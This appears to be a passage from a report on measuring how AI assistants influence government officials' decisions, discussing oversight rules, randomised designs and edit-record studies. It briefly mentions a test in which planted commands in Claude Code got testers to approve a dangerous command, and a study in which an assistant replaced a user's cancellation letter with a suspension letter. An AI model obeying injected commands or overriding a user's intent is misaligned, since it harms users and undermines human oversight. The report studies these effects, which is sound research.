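| Gujarat High Court policy | AI may not decide cases | AI may not draft orders or evaluate evidence | Relies mainly on keeping AI out of the reasoning |
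| California's Senate Bill 524 | The officer must review and sign | Leaves the AI free to write the first version | The agency must keep the first AI draft |

### Whether a rule can create a real choice

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that rules about the final decision do much good. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Canada, for example, required a person to make the final decision when a federal agency used a high-risk system, and Washington State required "meaningful human review" of important decisions involving facial recognition.

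According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them. The policies can then do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about poor tools and letting them shift blame for mistakes to the officials who use the tools.

Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Most of his examples fit this definition, such as a judge who receives a recommendation to release a defendant. His criticism of human oversight may apply even more strongly when an assistant leaves something out of a summary, because the official reading it receives no particular prediction that would prompt her to stop and think.

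The case for such rules is that an official who must decide, and has the authority to refuse, will sometimes stop a mistake. Call workers in Allegheny County did this when the child-welfare tool produced wrong scores. McDonald also noticed that some of the stated reasons for cancelling grants had no link to DEI. If DOGE had needed his genuine agreement, at least a few of those grants would probably not have been cancelled.

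But McDonald also let DOGE send the letters in his name, which made the terminations look lawful, much as Green describes. Green's fear about blame did not come true in court, where McMahon focused on the people who had run the process. That result took a lawsuit lasting about a year and thousands of documents, though, and few people who lose a benefits claim could manage that.

In the test with planted commands in Claude Code, most testers approved a dangerous command they were free to refuse. That result is harder for defenders of these rules to answer. A rule that only added an "approve or reject" button to an official's screen could easily lead to the same outcome.

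Rules can therefore create a decision point, but the official also needs enough knowledge and time to use it. A judge who anonymises her own judgment has the knowledge, while Fox and Cavanaugh had no experience with humanities grants and did not read the applications. Ascher proposes that agencies use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. That is a better test than whether somebody signed, but it is open to the objection that properly checking a summary of a long file can mean doing the work again.

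Green would put the main safeguard before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that any planned human oversight will work. It could use the algorithm only after the public has had a chance to review the justification and the plan has won democratic approval. The UK judiciary's steering group has a similar role in deciding which tools judges may use, but it is an internal body and its process is not public.

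This approach suits a risk score, which uses the same formula for every case. Approving a general-purpose assistant gives an agency much less control over how it is used, because each new prompt can create a new use. Fox's question about DEI put ChatGPT to a new use without changing the product. To catch that use in advance, NEH would have needed to review the question, the descriptions he pasted in and what he planned to do with the answers. An agency could do that for a standard tribunal template, but hardly for every request a caseworker types in a day. For many of those requests, her own judgement may be the only safeguard, even if Green is right about how unreliable it can be.

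## Ways to measure discretion without a single override

Researchers can measure an assistant's influence without counting overrides by giving officials different material about similar files and comparing their decisions. In a real agency, it would be unethical to give an official a worse summary of a claimant's file just to study the effect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem in college admissions by choosing at random between two equally defensible scores.

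### Two scores for one applicant

The experiment took place at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, based on its predicted chance of admission. The university offered the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. No score led automatically to admission or rejection, so the officers had no recommendation to override.

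Lee and colleagues built two models in the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models predicted past decisions about equally well and gave almost identical average scores, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model and didn't know which model had produced it.

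A direct comparison of the two models would have shown little even if officers had followed every score, because each model was the more generous one for about half of the applicants in dispute. Lee and colleagues instead compared the higher score with the lower one. If Y is 1 when an applicant gets in and 0 otherwise, and H and L are his higher and lower scores, they estimated

algorithmic sensitivity = average of Y(H) − Y(L)

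Nobody has to know which applicants deserved a place to calculate this.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 points. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect at the top of the range would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out heavy dependence on the score, but not an effect that applicants would care about.

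Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it but treated small differences as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't measure the effect of having a score at all, because officers saw one for every applicant.

### Two summaries for one file

An agency could adapt this design by having its assistant write two summaries of every file, one arranged by date and the other by issue. If the agency's lawyers considered the two equally sound, the software could choose one at random and store both.

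Suppose the agency does this for 2,000 benefits claims, and the assistant then drafts each decision from the summary the official saw.

| | Summary by date | Summary by issue |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts that officials edited | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Claims that officials granted | 520 (52%) | 440 (44%) |

The choice of summary changed the grant rate by 8 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

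√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0223

The 95% interval is therefore 8 ± 1.96 × 2.23, or about 3.6 to 12.4 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The edit rate does not capture the effect because it compares each decision with the draft the official received, and the summary had already influenced both. If the summaries had made no difference and officials had granted 48% of claims in both groups, the agency would still find 950 unedited drafts in each.

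The 8-point difference is the minimum share of claims that depended on the choice of summary. If 20% of claimants would win only with the summary by date, and 12% only with the summary by issue, the difference would still be 8 points even though the choice of summary would decide 32% of the claims. Researchers could find more of this influence by asking independent readers, before anyone decides the claim, which summary is more favourable to the claimant. They could then compare favourable with unfavourable summaries, as Lee and colleagues did with scores. The same method works for two drafts if the readers can agree on which is more favourable.

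Writing a second summary takes almost no effort, but experts need time to establish that both are equally defensible. The agency has to withdraw a summary that omits, for example, a doctor's letter about torture, so the design measures the effect of ordinary variation, not of the worst mistakes. The design can also harm applicants. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that applicants faced a real consequence when the less favourable of their scores was displayed. In the invented example, about 80 people lost claims they would have won with the other summary. An agency could set a rule in advance for stopping the trial and reviewing those claims, or use closed files, though officials may take less care when no claimant is waiting.

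### Switching the assistant on at single stages

Comparing two summaries doesn't show what officials would have decided without an assistant. To find out, an agency could switch the assistant on for some stages of the work and off for others. Five stages give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, with only about 62 of the 2,000 files in each. The margin of error for each stage's average effect is still about 4.4 points, because the estimate uses all 2,000 files, half with the assistant on at that stage and half with it off.

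Interactions between stages are harder to measure, and they matter most when AI shapes the whole workflow. Suppose officials grant 48% of claims without AI, 46% with only an AI summary, 47% with only an AI draft and 40% with both. Adding the separate effects would predict 45%, so using both lowers the rate by another 5 points. With 500 files in each of the four groups, the margin of error for that extra effect is about 8.8 points, so researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Halving the margin would take 8,000 files in total. Testing each stage by itself needs only six groups, including one with no AI, but cannot detect interactions.

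Officials may also use another assistant when the official one is off, as Kim and colleagues found when conference reviewers admitted breaking a ban.

It helps to record how people work as well as what they decide. In the negotiation experiment by Ma and colleagues, people who built the analysis with the AI step by step asked for a wider range of analysis than people who received a completed analysis, and they found that the work took less effort. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compares two workflows for AI-assisted economic research, one that required human approval at certain stages and one that let the same language model run without approval. The researchers did not measure how much time or attention people gave to approvals, so the experiment tests the workflow as a whole and cannot show how people used their discretion within it.

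### Asking for a provisional judgement

Researchers can measure changes of mind more directly by asking an official what she thinks before the assistant gives her anything. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this judge-advisor design, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and predict again. The comparison also works when the AI recommends nothing. If a caseworker would set a payment at £50 after reading the file, and sets it at £62 after reading an AI summary, she has moved by £12. Some of that change may come from thinking about the file twice, so the study also needs officials who reconsider without AI.

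If researchers know what a person intended, they can also check whether the finished document carries it out. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an assistant replaced one group's cancellation letter with a suspension letter. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 sent the substituted letter and only seven sent one that cancelled. Counting sign-offs would not have revealed the problem, because 87% of the group sent a letter, compared with 88% of people whose assistant complied.

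Asking people for a provisional judgement can change their final one. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their answers. A study that asks for a provisional judgement may therefore underestimate an assistant's influence in offices that don't ask for one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before seeing any AI output, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a mistaken first answer.

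A provisional judgement can influence the assistant too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 doctors. When doctors pasted in their own answers with the case, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered without seeing a doctor's view. The comparison was exploratory and the model is now old. An agency can avoid the problem by generating the assistant's text beforehand and hiding it until the official has answered.

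The main drawback is the time it takes, since an official has to read the file to form her own view. An agency could limit this by asking for provisional judgements in only one in 20 files, chosen at random. Comparing final decisions in those files with decisions in the rest would also show how much asking for a provisional judgement affects the outcome.

### Analysing edit records

Edit records take no extra time from officials, and hospitals already produce them on a large scale. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) started with 98,311 pairs of AI drafts and finished sections of medical notes and kept 62,811, in which clinicians had dropped 216,199 sentences, replaced 52,542 and added 165,939. Clinicians also vary in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*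 (2026) sorted 207 clinicians into 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and four who changed almost nothing.

But the number of edits is a poor measure of their importance. In its instructions for classifying changes to hospital discharge summaries, *Actionable Feedback* (2026) notes that some edits are purely stylistic and others introduce new errors. A one-word edit, such as changing "refuse" to "grant", can reverse a decision.

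Comparing a draft with what a professional would have written alone is more informative. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) does this for messages to patients by counting the points the two versions share, those a clinician would delete and those she would add. Suppose a draft makes ten points and a clinician writing alone makes eight, six of which are also in the draft. To match her own message, she would have to delete four points and add two. If clinicians who start from the draft delete only one and add none, the draft has probably led them to keep three points they would not have made and leave out two they would have.

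This comparison requires some people to write from scratch. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study of this kind, in which nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft themselves or telling the AI what to change. Many edits adapted a generic answer to local practice. Telling the AI what to change took less effort but introduced errors, so a record with few keystrokes may hide both a large revision and a new mistake.

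Edit records also miss influence that leaves no trace in the text or chat. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 43 doctors gave their own answers before reading the AI's output. Of these, 14 typed nothing to the AI beyond what the study required, but all 14 still changed an answer after reading its output.

### Comparing offices as they adopt an assistant

Agencies seldom introduce an assistant in every office at once, so researchers can compare offices that have it with offices still waiting. Suppose the grant rate falls from 48% to 43% in the offices that adopt early and from 47% to 46% in the others. The estimated effect of adoption is the difference between the two declines, a 4-point drop in the grant rate.

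The estimate covers all the effects of adoption, including those of training, local habits and changes in workload. It takes little work to produce if the agency already records its decisions, but it can't show which stage of the work was responsible. It will also be wrong if the early offices would have changed anyway, perhaps because they adopted the assistant to clear a growing backlog. Randomising the order of adoption would fix this, though an agency with six offices has too few for a reliable result. The starting date would also be less meaningful if staff were already using a chatbot.

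| Design | What it identifies | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defensible summaries or drafts | Whether the version an official sees changes her decision | Expert review of both versions, and some claimants get the less favourable one | Both versions may push officials the same way |
| Single stages on or off | The effect of each stage and how stages combine | Many files, especially for interactions | Officials use AI when it is supposed to be off |
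| Provisional judgement | How far each official moves | A full reading of the file | The question changes the official's behaviour, or the assistant's |
| Edit records | What people change in a draft | Storage, confidentiality and classifying the edits | Influence before the draft leaves no edit |
| Offices as they adopt | The effect of the whole package | Little, if good records exist | Early adopters differ from the rest |

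Edit records are the best test of whether overrides go unseen, and the other designs are better at testing whether officials have lost influence over the result.

### Officials who carry habits between files

An official who sees AI summaries for half of her files may begin to organise the other half in the same way. Her unassisted files then no longer show how she would work without AI.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a similar problem with risk scores. In one version, a judge becomes more willing to follow a tool as she sees it in a larger share of her cases. If ρ is the average gap between the tool's decisions and her own, b is her initial chance of following it when they disagree, and s is the share of cases in which she sees it, then

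effect on decisions = ρ × (b + a × s)

where a measures how strongly exposure affects her. With ρ = 0.25, b = 0.2 and a = 0.4, showing her the tool in half her cases changes decisions by 10 percentage points. Showing it in every case changes them by 15, so a trial that randomised her cases would underestimate the effect of full adoption. The error goes the other way if frequent high-risk warnings make her less responsive.

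Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over in the Dane County bail trial and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffles the order of cases but keeps the share with a risk assessment the same, so it could not detect a habit that depends on that share. This is a good reason to doubt the test, but Raji and Liu's estimates come from simulations and don't show that the judge had such a habit.

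An agency could avoid mixing conditions by giving each official only one kind of summary, but the estimate would be less precise. Suppose 40 officials each decide 50 of the 2,000 claims, and differences between officials account for 5% of the variation in decisions. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The interval around the same 8-point effect widens to about −0.1 to 16.1 points and now includes zero.

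Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with repeated exposure to an algorithm. They propose a "stepped double wedge" trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, some start using it on different dates and some stop on different dates.

For example, suppose people who never use the tool decide 70% of cases correctly, and first-time users 78%. Long-term users decide 74% correctly, but only 66% once they lose the tool. The tool immediately adds 8 points, habituation removes 4 of them, and people who lose the tool do 4 points worse than if they had never used it. A study of long-term users alone would show a modest benefit but not the loss of skill. A 12-month trial with monthly changes has 24 different schedules, so it needs at least 24 officials,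 and many more for a precise answer.

### Changing models and missing right answers

The trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose is designed for tools that make a single recommendation and don't change, which rules out many language models. An agency could ask its supplier to freeze a version. It could also randomise files throughout the trial, so that any update affects both groups at the same time and the result is an average over the versions. A comparison between offices is more easily distorted by updates, because one may arrive just as new offices join.

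Even a frozen model can give different answers to the same request, as Everett and colleagues saw when doctors entered identical cases, so the agency has to store the text each official received. It could also keep comparing two summaries in a small share of files to detect whether a new model makes the choice between them matter more.

These steps don't show whether granting 52% of claims is better than granting 44%. Appeals are a poor guide, because a claimant who doesn't know that the summary omitted a letter has less reason to appeal. A panel of experienced officials could decide a random sample of claims from the full files, without seeing either summary. If the panel members often disagreed, that would suggest many of the claims have no agreed answer, though the agency might still object to letting the choice of summary decide them.

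When a task has a right answer, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) recommends comparing people using AI with both people alone and the AI alone. In its analysis of melanoma cases, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. It also cautions that seeing a case once may affect how someone judges it later, which is a risk for any panel that reuses familiar files.

### Which findings about risk scores to test again

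Some findings about risk scores concern how officials respond when an agency changes what they see or must do, and researchers can test these directly with an assistant. They could test Albright's finding that recommendations have an effect beyond predictions by giving some officials a summary and others the same summary with a proposed outcome. They could also test whether officials notice mistakes, as the Allegheny County call workers did, by planting a wrong date in some summaries of closed files and an omission in others.

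Researchers could also vary whether an official must justify her edits, or whether her supervisor can see the draft. This would test for the deference and blame-shifting that they could only infer from the risk-score studies.

The example of Virginia judges' leniency towards young offenders partly applies here. A researcher can easily check whether an assistant changes how officials treat young people, but needs a legal or moral argument to call the change an improvement.

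The finding that about 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm relied on a fixed ranking of defendants and on their later conduct. An assistant that drafts benefit decisions provides neither, so a similar study of the officials who use it would need a new measure. Researchers could compare each official's decisions with an expert panel's, but that would only measure agreement with the panel.

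Override rates need replacing too, because an assistant that shapes the whole workflow has no single output to override. Researchers could rerun an official's first request 100 times, with the same model and documents, to see what the assistant usually proposes. If 97 of the drafts grant the claim and she signed a refusal, something she did after that request probably changed the outcome, even if she never edited the final draft. The measure would fail if her first request already asked for a refusal.
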